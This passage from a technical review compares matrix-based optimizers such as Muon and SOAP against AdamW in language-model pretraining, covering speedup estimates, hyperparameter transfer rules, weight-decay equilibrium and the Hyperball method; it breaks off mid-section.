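Both matrix-based optimizers kept a useful lead over AdamW at 16×, or about 320 tokens per parameter. SOAP's loss was 0.016 lower than AdamW's at 130 million parameters and 0.011 lower at 300 million. Going from 8× to 16× had lowered AdamW's loss by 0.055 at the smaller size and 0.042 at the larger. If the next doubling helped AdamW no more than that, SOAP's speedup was at least 1.2× at both sizes.

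### A steady lead of about 2×

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reached a very different result. They work mostly at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and they found that Muon needs only about 52% of AdamW's compute, a multiplier of about 1.9×. They trained five Llama-style models:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate |
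|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 399M | 12 | 1,536 | 8.9B | 22 | 0.00095 |
| 545M | 14 | 1,792 | 14.0B | 26 | 0.00091 |
| 822M | 16 | 2,048 | 20.8B | 25 | 0.00088 |
| 1.1B | 18 | 2,304 | 28.5B | 26 | 0.00086 |
| 1.5B | 20 | 2,560 | 38.9B | 26 | 0.00083 |

All five are close to 1×, between 1.1× and 1.3× by the usual convention. The models grow in depth and width together, while those of Wen and colleagues grow only in width.

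For these runs, Liu and colleagues added weight decay to Muon and multiplied the update of each $A$-by-$B$ matrix by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes its typical entry about as large as in an AdamW update. This let them tune AdamW's hyperparameters by grid search and reuse them for Muon. Reusing AdamW's settings could only have hurt Muon, but settings that were poor for AdamW would have inflated Muon's lead.

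They fitted a power law without a floor to each optimizer's losses, with $C$ as training compute:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute $C_A$ that AdamW needs to match a Muon run with compute $C_M$:

$$\frac{C_A}{C_M} = \left(\frac{2.608}{2.506}\right)^{1/0.054} C_M^{\,0.052/0.054\,-\,1} \approx 2.09\, C_M^{-0.037}$$

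The exponents differ slightly in AdamW's favor, so the multiplier falls as compute grows. The largest of the five models used about 16 times as much compute as the smallest, and the fitted multiplier falls by about 10% over that range. That figure is rough because the published exponents have only two significant digits. "Steady" is a fair description of the multiplier, and the fit doesn't suggest that the lead widens.

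The disagreement with Wen and colleagues comes from the losses themselves, not from how each study measures speedup. Applying the interpolation that Qiu and colleagues used to the 1× losses of Wen and colleagues gives Muon compute multipliers of 1.49×, 1.32×, 1.34× and 1.17× from the smallest model to the largest, close to the token speedups. On the fits of Liu and colleagues, a compute multiplier of 1.9× means that Muon's loss is about 3.5% lower than AdamW's for the same compute. In the grid of Wen and colleagues, the gap at 1× is 1.2% at 520 million parameters and 0.7% at 1.2 billion.

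Wen and colleagues point to the AdamW baseline. Liu and colleagues used AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.001, while the best rates Wen and colleagues found were 0.008 at 130 and 300 million parameters, 0.004 at 520 million and 0.002 at 1.2 billion. An undertuned baseline is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the best rate also depends on the architecture, batch size and data, and Liu and colleagues did search for their learning rates. Rerunning their five models with a higher AdamW rate would test this explanation.

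It is unclear whether wider weight matrices explain the decline in Muon's lead. The smallest of Liu and colleagues' five models is as wide as Wen and colleagues' largest, at 1,536. If width alone caused the decline, all five should show a small lead, but none does. Either a weak baseline hides the decline in these models, or something other than width causes it. Qiu and colleagues, who found a steady 1.4× lead at 1× for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, fall between the two studies.

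The paper has little evidence on training budget. Liu and colleagues trained one model, with about 800 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens, roughly five times its budget in the table. Loss fell fastest at first with Muon without weight decay, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either Muon without it or AdamW. They also observed that, without weight decay, Muon's gains shrink as models get larger and train on more tokens. They didn't convert the result at 100 billion tokens into a speedup, so their 1.9× speedup applies only to the 1× budget.

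### Parameters or tokens

Whether an optimizer's advantage grows with parameter count and whether it grows with training tokens are separate questions, but people often use evidence about one to answer the other. An example is the best-known figure from the grid, a 1.1× speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's speedup was 1.41× for the smallest model at a token multiple of 1× and 1.09× for the largest at 8×, but both model size and token multiple changed between those cells. Increasing only the size lowers the speedup from 1.41× to 1.18×, and increasing the tokens then lowers it to 1.09×. Increasing the tokens first lowers it to 1.38×, and increasing the size then lowers it to 1.09×. Model size accounts for more of the drop in either order.

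The size effect is weaker when the same cells are compared at similar token counts. At 21 to 24 billion tokens, Muon's speedup was 1.20× at 300 million parameters, 1.22× at 520 million and 1.18× at 1.2 billion. At 42 to 48 billion tokens, the speedups were 1.20×, 1.20× and 1.12×. Some of the decline with model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter may therefore come from larger models training on more tokens.

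Whether the advantage grows with training tokens also depends on how it is measured. In their 2025 slides, Wen and colleagues conclude that the difference between update rules "diminishes with more data", while the paper reports that the speedup increases with data. Both statements fit the same runs because the gap in loss shrinks with more data while the number of tokens needed to close it grows.

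Liu and colleagues varied only parameter count, so we can't tell from their results whether the steady lead they found would hold for an overtrained model. Wen and colleagues also varied training budget, but their 1.2-billion-parameter runs stop at 8×, far short of the most heavily trained real models.

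## Learning rate and weight decay as models grow

One study found that Muon's lead over AdamW was 1.1× for a model of about a billion parameters, and another found 1.9×. Much of the difference may come from hyperparameters. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model grows, but hardly anyone has the compute to search for them again at full size. Researchers instead tune a small model and use a rule to set the values for the large one, which is called *hyperparameter transfer*. If the rule suits AdamW but not Muon, Muon's measured lead will shrink with model size even if a well-tuned Muon would have kept it.

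### Settings that stop working

The AdamW runs that Wen and colleagues published for the 1× budget show how quickly a good learning rate becomes a poor one. Within each column of the table, only the learning rate changes, with the other settings held at their best values for that model size. A dash means they list no run.

| Learning rate | 130M | 300M | 520M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | – | – | – | 2.905 |
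| 0.004 | 3.550 | 3.272 | 3.110 | 2.916 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | 3.264 | 7.837 | 7.347 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 | 7.760 | 7.756 | – |

A loss above 7 means that training broke down, since the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of less than 0.1%. A learning rate of 0.008 is best at 130 and 300 million parameters, but it makes training break down at 520 million. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. At 1.2 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.004 trains the model without trouble, and its loss looks reasonable unless one has also tried 0.002, which lowers the loss by 0.011, about as much as training on 10% more tokens would.

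A learning rate that is too low hurts training as much as one that is too high. The GPT-3 baseline recipe had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and a better rate made it up to 2× faster. In the 130-million-parameter sweep above, the best rate was 13 times higher than the baseline's.

Even a tuned baseline can mislead if the training data is poorly shuffled. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but according to Wen and colleagues, its data loader didn't fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate in that setup was much lower than with shuffled text. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant speedup over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

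Researchers also cannot safely copy settings from one optimizer to another. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion.

### The three tuning phases of Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues couldn't search every setting of every optimizer on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, so they searched thoroughly on small models and narrowed the search as the models grew.

In phase one, they tuned every hyperparameter, one at a time. For AdamW these were the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$, batch size and the threshold for gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients. They started from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper. They tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter, kept the best value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, moved to the next, and repeated the cycle until nothing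 helped. They did this for the three smaller models at 1× and for the smallest model at 2×, 4× and 8× as well.

On the 300-million-parameter model at 1×, AdamW started this search with a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Together the two changes reduced the loss by 0.035, almost as much as Muon's 0.040 lead over the tuned AdamW at that size.

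A search that changes one setting at a time stops when no single change helps, but changing two settings together might still help. Learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ) are a likely pair, because AdamW and Muon shrink the weights at each step by a fraction ηλ.

In phase two, they worked out which hyperparameters need retuning. If one value of a hyperparameter appeared in a near-best configuration in all six settings, they fixed it at that value. They retuned the rest on the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at 2×, 4× and 8×. They retuned four hyperparameters for AdamW (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), three for SOAP (learning rate, warmup and block size), and only the learning rate for Muon and Kron.

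This gave them a best value for each of these hyperparameters at twelve combinations of model size and budget. In phase three, they fitted a formula to the twelve values, separately for each optimizer and hyperparameter:

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

Here $h$ is the best value of the hyperparameter, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters are fitted constants. They computed $h$ for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, rounded it to their grid and trained with it. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so a fit with $A = 0.5$ and $B = \beta = 0$ would make the hyperparameter fall as 1/width.

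The fit has four constants but is based on only three model sizes, and its learning rates come from a grid whose values double at each step. It did well in the only check against a full search, for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and the 1× training budget. No full search was done for Muon or SOAP at that size, or for any optimizer on the longer budgets.

### How an update should scale with width

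A formula can also be derived instead of fitted. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector $x$ with $d_{in}$ entries by a weight matrix $W$ to get an output with $d_{out}$ entries, and a typical entry of $x$ stays the same size as the network gets wider. An optimizer step changes the matrix to $W - \eta Q$, where $Q$ is the update the optimizer computes from the gradient. For another input $x'$, the output changes by $-\eta Q x'$.

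A typical entry of this change must stay the same size as the network gets wider. If it grew, training would eventually diverge, and if it shrank, wide layers would hardly learn. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced this approach in 2021 as the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. Qiu and colleagues derived the rules for a range of matrix-based optimizers in December 2025.

For a single training example, the gradient has entries $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ measures how fast the loss rises with the layer's $i$-th output. On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, which leaves only the sign. The change in output $i$ is then η times

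$$(Qx')_i = \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i) \sum_{j=1}^{d_{in}} \mathrm{sign}(x_j)\, x'_j$$

The sum has $d_{in}$ terms. They don't cancel out, because $x$ and $x'$ have passed through the same earlier layers and so resemble each other. The sum therefore grows in proportion to $d_{in}$, and η has to shrink to compensate:

$$\eta_{\text{AdamW}} \propto \frac{1}{d_{in}}$$

Muon sets singular values to 1. The gradient from one example has a single nonzero singular value, $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, so Muon in effect divides by it:

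$$(Qx')_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\lVert\delta\rVert} \cdot \frac{x \cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The vector $\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ has length 1 spread over $d_{out}$ entries, so each entry is about $1/\sqrt{d_{out}}$. The dot product $x \cdot x'$ grows as $d_{in}$ and the length $\lVert x\rVert$ as $\sqrt{d_{in}}$, so the right-hand fraction grows as $\sqrt{d_{in}}$. The whole change therefore grows as $\sqrt{d_{in}/d_{out}}$, which gives

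$$\eta_{\text{Muon}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{out}}{d_{in}}}$$

This is constant at every width for a square matrix. It is also constant for the rectangular matrices in these models because their sides keep a 1:4 ratio, from 512 by 2,048 in the smallest model to 1,536 by 6,144 in the largest.

The two-by-two example from earlier gives some intuition. AdamW's update there was a matrix of ones, which stretched one direction by 2. An $n$-by-$n$ matrix of ones stretches one direction by $n$, so AdamW's updates get stronger as the matrix grows unless the learning rate falls. Muon's updates stretch by 1 at any size.

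The derivation covers one step on one example in a very wide network, so it needs testing. Qiu and colleagues trained three-layer models with widths from 128 to 4,096 on 100 million tokens. When they didn't adjust the learning rate for width, the best rate changed as the models got wider. With the width rules, the best rate was more stable for every optimizer they tried, and for Muon it hardly changed.

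SOAP was an exception because the calculation assumes that the gradient has only a few nonzero entries in SOAP's rotated coordinates. With realistic batches, nearly all entries are nonzero, and SOAP scales even the tiny ones up to full size. Splitting each matrix into blocks of a fixed size restored a stable learning rate, since the blocks don't grow with the model.

Wen and colleagues didn't use these rules, but the learning rates they found by search roughly agree with them. AdamW's best rate at width 512 was 0.008, so the 1/width rule predicts 0.0053, 0.004 and 0.0027 at the three larger widths. The searches found 0.008, 0.004 and 0.002, on a grid where each rate is double the one before. Muon's best rate was between 0.004 and 0.008 at both 300 and 520 million parameters, and the choice between those two values changed the loss by at most 0.009.

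The rules also help explain why Liu and colleagues could reuse AdamW's learning rates for Muon. Their multiplier for Muon's updates, $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ for an $A$-by-$B$ matrix, grows with width, and Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate drifts when only width changes. But Liu and colleagues' AdamW learning rates fell slowly with model size, from 0.00095 at width 1,536 to 0.00083 at width 2,560. For a square matrix, multiplying these rates by the multiplier gives a Muon rate of 0.0074 at the smaller width and 0.0084 at the larger, which is close to constant.

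Reusing AdamW's learning rates may work less well in other setups. The blogger lucaslingle used the same correction factor in models of 46 to 368 million parameters and swept learning rate and batch size together. Muon's best learning rate depended on model size and training tokens differently than AdamW's did, and the effect of training tokens had the opposite sign. lucaslingle suspects this is because Muon's best batch size grows more slowly with the token count.

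### Weight decay needs its own rule

Weight decay limits how large the weights grow, and so how much each step changes them. In the notation so far, each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight. Qiu and colleagues set this fraction directly, without multiplying by the learning rate, and found that its best value falls roughly as 1/width for every optimizer they tested.

AdamW follows this rule if λ stays constant, because its learning rate falls as 1/width. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall, so a constant λ makes the decay per step too strong in wide models. The table shows the calculation for scaling from width 512 to 1,536, starting from the best values Qiu and colleagues found for their smallest model.

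| | Width 512 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW learning rate | 0.004 | 0.0013 |
| AdamW decay per step | 0.0002 | 0.000067 |
| AdamW λ (decay ÷ learning rate) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Muon learning rate | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Muon decay per step | 0.00032 | 0.00011 |
| Muon λ (decay ÷ learning rate) | 0.04 | 0.013 |

At the larger width, keeping λ at 0.04 makes Muon's decay three times too strong, and dividing its learning rate by three, as one would for AdamW, makes its updates three times too small.

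Qiu and colleagues don't know why scaling weight decay as 1/width works. It may be a proxy for the length of the run. At 20 tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, wider models train for more steps, so a smaller decay per step keeps the total decay from growing as much. One of their side experiments gives this some support, since the best decay per step stayed constant when they varied model size but held total compute fixed. Across their four main models, the width triples while the number of tokens grows about sevenfold, so scaling decay by width and scaling it by run length would give different settings for large models.

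### A steady 1.4×

Qiu and colleagues tested the rules on four Llama-style models with the same widths and depth as Wen and colleagues' models. They put the models at 190 million, 380 million, 640 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer extensively on the smallest model and used the rules to choose its settings for the other three.

Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a compute multiplier of around 1.4× over AdamW from the smallest model to the largest when their learning rate and weight decay followed scaling rules for model size. When these settings stayed constant across sizes, all three leads shrank rapidly. The AdamW baseline followed the scaling rules in every comparison, so poor scaling of AdamW didn't inflate the results.

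For Muon, applying the scaling rules to only the learning rates or only the weight decay lost much of the gain. Scaling both as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, gave Muon a speedup of less than 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's speedup on the same model was therefore either 1.4× or under 1.1×, depending on a threefold difference in learning rate.

The learning rate rule leaves the learning rate of Muon's matrices unchanged, so its effect on Muon runs must come from the layers that Adam trains instead. These are the embedding table and the output layer, which turns the final vector into token probabilities. The output layer's input dimension grows with the model's width, so its learning rate has to fall as the width increases.

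To check the transferred settings, they halved and doubled the learning rate and the weight decay on the larger models. None of these changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, their estimate of the noise between identical runs. But the best learning rate drifted slowly downward with size, and they warn that the 1/width rule may break down in still larger models. They point to earlier and larger sweeps with Adam in which the rule gave learning rates well above the best ones.

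The study has some important limits:

- The main comparison trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so it can't test the 8× budget, where Wen and colleagues found Muon's smallest lead.
- Batches hold about 0.12 million tokens, compared with at least 0.4 million in the tuned runs of Wen and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues expect larger batches to favor matrix-based optimizers, which would make 1.4× a lower bound.
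- Only the smallest model had a full search. A factor-of-two check around the predicted settings can rule out large errors, but other hyperparameters, such as momentum, may also have moved.
- All four models have 32 layers. The researchers did test rules for depth on models with 3 to 192 layers, but those models were only 128 wide.

Some of their other data suggest the lead may not be perfectly steady. For the compute budgets of the three smaller models, they searched for the model size that gave each optimizer its lowest loss. Overall, they estimate the best ratio at 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, so Muon does best with a somewhat larger model trained on less text. The last column converts the gap in loss into compute using an exponent of 0.05.

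| Compute budget | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Muon's lead | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for 190M | 3.226 | 3.157 | 2.1% | 1.54× |
| As for 380M | 2.996 | 2.943 | 1.8% | 1.43× |
| As for 640M | 2.850 | 2.806 | 1.6% | 1.37× |

When each optimizer uses its best model size, Muon's lead falls by about a tenth over this range. This is weak evidence of a decline, because there are only three budgets and the estimated best sizes are noisy, but it's a reason not to assume that a "consistent" lead stays the same size.

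### Could poor transfer explain the fall to 1.1×?

Qiu and colleagues think poorly transferred hyperparameters are probably the main reason earlier studies disagree. In Wen and colleagues' test at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon would have needed a lead of about 0.030 at 1×, based on their fitted AdamW curve, to match its 1.31× speedup at 520 million parameters. Its actual lead was 0.019. AdamW's result worsened by the same 0.011 at this size when its learning rate was twice the best value, so one such error in Muon's settings could account for the whole drop in speedup between the two largest models. At 8×, an error of about 0.006 would be enough.

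Such an error could have entered in two places. The first is Muon's weight decay, which Wen and colleagues classed as a setting that doesn't need retuning. They used λ = 0.1 in all of their longer runs at 300 and 520 million parameters. By the 1/width rule, λ should have fallen by a quarter between those two sizes and by half between 300 million and 1.2 billion. With a tolerance of 0.0064 in loss, they could easily have missed a drift like that. The second is the learning rate for the layers that AdamW trains in a Muon run. It was 0.3 times Muon's in each of the base settings at 300 and 520 million parameters, whereas the width rules call for the output layer's rate to fall relative to Muon's.

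But transfer can't explain all of the decline in Muon's speedup. At 1×, the speedup had already fallen from 1.41× at 130 million parameters to 1.29× at 300 million, and both models had a full search. The best decay per step probably also depends on the number of steps. Wen and colleagues used larger batches, which meant fewer steps, so a λ of 0.1 may have suited their 1.2-billion-parameter runs well enough. A direct test would be to repeat the Muon runs at that size with λ between 0.03 and 0.05 and a lower learning rate for the output layer.

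The benchmark by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, which also found that the lead of matrix-based optimizers shrinks with scale, raises a similar question. For a 720-million-parameter model, they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 carried over from smaller models. In sweeps at 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. They also improved Muon's results by tuning a separate learning rate for the embedding layers.

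### A trend that reverses after tuning

Xin compared two weight decay rules for Muon on much smaller models, but the results show how tuning can change the direction of a trend. Under the usual rule, each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, where η follows the learning rate schedule. The newer rule multiplies that fraction by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so the decay fades faster toward the end of training.

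Xin trained mixture-of-experts models at three sizes on 120 tokens per active parameter and measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text (lower is better). Both rules first shared a learning rate and weight decay predicted by a formula from MAI-Base-2, a large Microsoft model. Xin then tuned the product of learning rate and weight decay separately for each rule.

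| Active parameters | Gap at shared settings | Gap after tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9M | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9M | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0M | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

Tuning removed about 90% of the newer rule's gain at the smallest model size. As the models grew eightfold, the gain shrank by almost a third at shared settings but grew by about 40% after tuning.

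The shared settings decayed the weights too strongly for both rules, and this hurt the older rule more. The older rule's best product of learning rate and weight decay was 0.19 times the shared value at the smallest size and 0.33 times at the largest. The shared settings therefore got closer to the older rule's best value as the models grew, and its apparent disadvantage shrank for a reason unrelated to the merits of the newer rule.

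The growth in the tuned gap is less certain than the 90% figure. The largest model has only 15 million active parameters, far fewer than any model in the AdamW comparisons. Xin ran multiple random seeds only at the smallest size, where the newer rule did better with all four. The gap there varied by about 0.0007 between seeds, while its total growth from the smallest model to the largest is 0.0015. At the largest size, the estimated best settings for both rules also lie outside the range Xin sampled.

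Xin also tested transfer by predicting the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones. The predicted products were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using them raised the loss by 0.0014 for the older rule and 0.0020 for the newer one. Because the loss rose for both rules, the gap between them would have shrunk only from 0.0051 to 0.0045. If Xin had tuned the older rule at the largest size and used the predicted setting only for the newer one, the gap would have been 0.0031, about 40% too small. Wen and colleagues' tuning was similarly uneven at 1.2 billion parameters and 1×, where AdamW had a full search and Muon ran mostly on predicted settings.

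## Weight norms and the size of each step

The two versions of Muon that Xin compared compute the same update from the gradient and differ only in weight decay, the rate at which they shrink the weights, yet the apparent size of the gap between them depended on that rate. In modern language models the loss hardly depends on how large the weights are, but weight decay still matters because it controls how far each update rotates a weight matrix. This suggests one reason why Muon's lead over AdamW might fade in larger models, and several groups have tried to preserve it by controlling that rotation directly.

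### Why a matrix's size hardly matters

Language models contain normalization layers, which rescale a vector so that its entries have a typical size of 1. Suppose one of them comes right after a weight matrix $W$. Doubling $W$ doubles the vector it produces, and the normalization layer removes the factor of two, so the loss stays the same:

$$L(cW) = L(W) \quad \text{for any } c > 0$$

Such a matrix is *scale-invariant*, meaning that only its direction matters. Its direction is the matrix divided by its *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real models fit this description only approximately. In the GPT-2-style network that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *HyperTransfer*, only the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are exactly scale-invariant. For many other matrices, the learned multipliers in a nearby normalization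 layer can compensate for a change in size.

If size doesn't matter, weight decay can't help by keeping the weights small for its own sake. But size still affects training, because the same step turns a large matrix less than a small one. Write $R$ for the weight norm and $U$ for the norm of the update before the learning rate multiplies it (both are plain numbers here, not matrices). A step of length $\eta U$ at right angles to the weights turns the matrix by about

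$$\text{angular step} \approx \frac{\eta U}{R}$$

radians. Muon sets every singular value to 1, so its update to a 1,536-by-6,144 matrix has a norm of √1,536, or about 39, whatever the size of the gradient. If the weight norm is also 39, a learning rate of 0.004 turns the matrix by 0.004 radians, about a quarter of a degree. If the weights grow to twice that size, the same learning rate turns it half as far.

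Researchers call this quantity, or a version without $U$, the *effective learning rate*. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) uses it to explain why comparisons between optimizers can change dramatically with the weight decay convention, even when the rest of the update is identical.

### The equilibrium between growth and decay

Updates tend to be nearly perpendicular to the weights. For a scale-invariant matrix the gradient is exactly perpendicular, since moving straight outward or inward doesn't change the loss, and random noise in millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step always lengthens the matrix:

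$$R_{t+1}^2 = R_t^2 + \eta^2 U^2$$

Without weight decay, the weight norm keeps growing. After many steps at a constant learning rate, $R_t$ is about $\eta U\sqrt{t}$, so the angular step is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Raising the learning rate doesn't make the angular step larger, because the norm grows in proportion.

Weight decay first multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$:

$$R_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 R_t^2 + \eta^2 U^2$$

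The norm stops changing when shrinkage cancels growth. Setting $R_{t+1} = R_t = R$ and dropping the tiny $\eta^2\lambda^2$ term gives

$$2\eta\lambda R^2 = \eta^2U^2, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\eta U^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{angular step} = \frac{\eta U}{R} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

At equilibrium, the angular step does not depend on the size of the update. It depends on learning rate and weight decay only through their product. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* with two AdamW runs, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, the other with 0.004 and 0.1. The training losses nearly overlapped, while the query and key matrices were about twice as large in the second run, as the formula for $R$ predicts.

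Momentum complicates the picture. Each update overlaps with the previous ones, which the weights already contain, so it points slightly outward. Wen, Dang and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for gradients that are pure noise. For AdamW, they got

$$\text{angular step} = \sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda\,(1-\beta_1)}{1+(1-\eta\lambda)\beta_1}}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.0004$, as in the two runs above, the angular step is 0.0065 radians, while the perpendicular formula gives 0.028. The update is only about 3 degrees from perpendicular, but it leans outward at every step, so the equilibrium norm is more than four times larger than that formula predicts. Muon's correction is at most as large as AdamW's at the same momentum constant, so copying AdamW's learning rate and weight decay doesn't give Muon the same angular step.

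### Short runs and long runs

Each step multiplies the difference between the squared norm $R_t^2$ and its equilibrium value by about $1-2\eta\lambda$, so the difference falls to about 37% of its starting value after $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. The table uses the perpendicular formula with a weight decay of 0.1.

| Learning rate | Angular step at equilibrium | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.011 | 8,300 |
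| 0.004 | 0.028 | 1,250 |
| 0.008 | 0.040 | 625 |

The first learning rate is the one in the GPT-3 baseline recipe. At that rate, the 5,700-step run that Yuan and colleagues used for a 124-million-parameter model ends before the norm has settled. Weight decay has only begun to act, and the angular step is mostly falling on its own. The 1.2-billion-parameter runs in the eleven-optimizer grid take about 46,000 steps at 1× and 370,000 at 8×. That gives the norm ample time to settle, and weight decay determines how fast the matrices turn.

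The learning rate schedule adds another difference between short and long runs. As the learning rate falls, the equilibrium norm falls too, but the weights take longer to reach it. With a linear decay to zero, the norm stays close to equilibrium until roughly $\sqrt{T/(2\eta_0\lambda)}$ steps before the end, where $T$ is the length of the run and $\eta_0$ the peak learning rate. If the settling time at the peak learning rate is 1,250 steps, the norm lags during the last 47% of a 5,700-step run but only the last 6% of a 370,000-step run. The angular step is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$ while the norm stays close to equilibrium, and falls almost in proportion to $\eta$ once the norm lags.

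The same settings therefore produce different sequences of angular steps at different training budgets, so a weight decay that suits a short run may not suit a long one. On this account, the rule that decay per step should fall as 1/width makes the angular step fall as 1/√width.

### A gain that shows up late

If weight decay keeps the angular step from collapsing, removing it should hurt long runs most. Wen, Dang and colleagues found that runs with weight decay have a higher loss early in training than runs without it, but a lower loss at the end. They picture the loss as a river valley. Large steps bounce the model up the hillsides, which raises the loss, but also carry it faster along the river. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the extra progress shows up as a lower loss.

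This fits Moonshot AI's observation that Muon without weight decay reduced the loss fastest at first but lost its advantage in larger models trained on more tokens. Without weight decay, small angular steps make up a larger share of a longer run.

A more direct test is to remove weight decay and adjust the learning rate so that the angular step stays the same throughout training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with a 124-million-parameter model in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They first trained it using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 and recorded the ratio of learning rate to weight norm at every step. They then trained it without weight decay, adjusting the learning rate to reproduce that ratio. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average.

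They also made weight norms follow prescribed paths and paired each path with a learning rate schedule that kept the ratio the same. One schedule rose through the run, another fell and a third went up and down. They made 26 such comparisons, using models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters and the optimizers AdamW, Muon and Signum (which uses only signs). The median difference from the reference run was 0.0025, and none exceeded 0.005. Changing only the random seed for the initial weights or the data order made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016 in their most-tested setup.

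The match was less exact without QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys inside the attention layers. Removing it raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and fixing the learned multipliers of the other normalization layers as well raised it to 0.018. The second increase is puzzling because fixed multipliers make the network more scale-invariant, so the explanation in terms of angles is evidently incomplete. Differences of a few thousandths also aren't negligible in comparisons as close as those at 1.2 billion parameters and 8×.

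### Hyperball

Wen, Dang and colleagues, whose lead author also led the eleven-optimizer grid, introduced a way to set the angular step directly. *Hyperball* wraps around an existing optimizer such as Adam or Muon and replaces weight decay. For each matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, it works as follows:

1. Before training, record the weight norm $R$ of the initial matrix.
2. At each step, compute the update $u_t$ with the existing optimizer.
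3. Rescale the update to length $\eta R$ and subtract it from the weights.
4. Rescale the result so that its norm is $R$ again.

In one formula,

$$W_{t+1} = R \cdot \frac{W_t - \eta R\, u_t/\lVert u_t\rVert}{\big\lVert W_t - \eta R\, u_t/\lVert u_t\rVert \big\rVert}$$

For a matrix with norm 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, step 3 moves the weights by 0.1. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, the norm grows to 10.0005, and step 4 shrinks it back to 10. The matrix has turned by 0.01 radians, so the learning rate directly sets the angle of each step, without waiting for the norm to settle. Adam still trains the embeddings and the multipliers in the normalization layers, where size can carry information.

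The main experiment used 1.2-billion-parameter models at training budgets from 1× to 8×. Muon with weight decay led AdamW by about 10%, in line with the earlier grid. Muon with Hyperball led by 20–30%, and its lead grew with the training budget. This held in two setups, one with QK-Norm and one without.

The gain is probably larger than noise, because a 1.3× speedup at 8× corresponds to a loss gap of about 0.010 on the AdamW curve fitted earlier for this model size, and run-to-run noise is about 0.003. The paper's summary describes the 20–30% as a gain over weight decay baselines, but the speedup is measured against AdamW. Muon with Hyperball therefore has a speedup of about 1.09× to 1.18× over Muon with weight decay, which saves about 8–15% of the tokens.

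Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained a 130-million-parameter model on 1 to 128 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate for each version of Muon at each budget. The largest budget is about 49×, three times the longest in the earlier grid. Muon with Hyperball had the lower loss at every budget, so its advantage at this size is unlikely to come from a badly chosen learning rate. The experiment has no AdamW runs, so it can't show how Muon's lead over AdamW changes at these budgets.

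Hyperball may also make tuning on small models more reliable. The researchers varied depth from 4 to 512 layers in networks 128 wide, training each on 10 billion tokens. The best learning rate drifted by about 1.4× with Hyperball, compared with about 3× for AdamW and 4× for Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, the drift was also 1.4× when width varied from 128 to 2,048 in four-layer networks. The learning rates tried were spaced by a factor of √2, so 1.4× is one step between them and the true drift could be smaller. These networks are either very narrow or very shallow, and all had the same training budget. In a test at 8 billion parameters, the researchers chose the settings by hand.

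### Learned magnitudes

Hyperball fixes one overall size per matrix. Hägele and colleagues argue that this gives up something useful. Normalization can undo a change in the size of the whole matrix, but not a change in the relative sizes of its rows, which determine how strongly each output feature comes through. Their *magnitude–direction decoupling* splits each matrix into three parts:

$$W = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_{\text{row}})\;\widehat{W}\;\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_{\text{col}})$$

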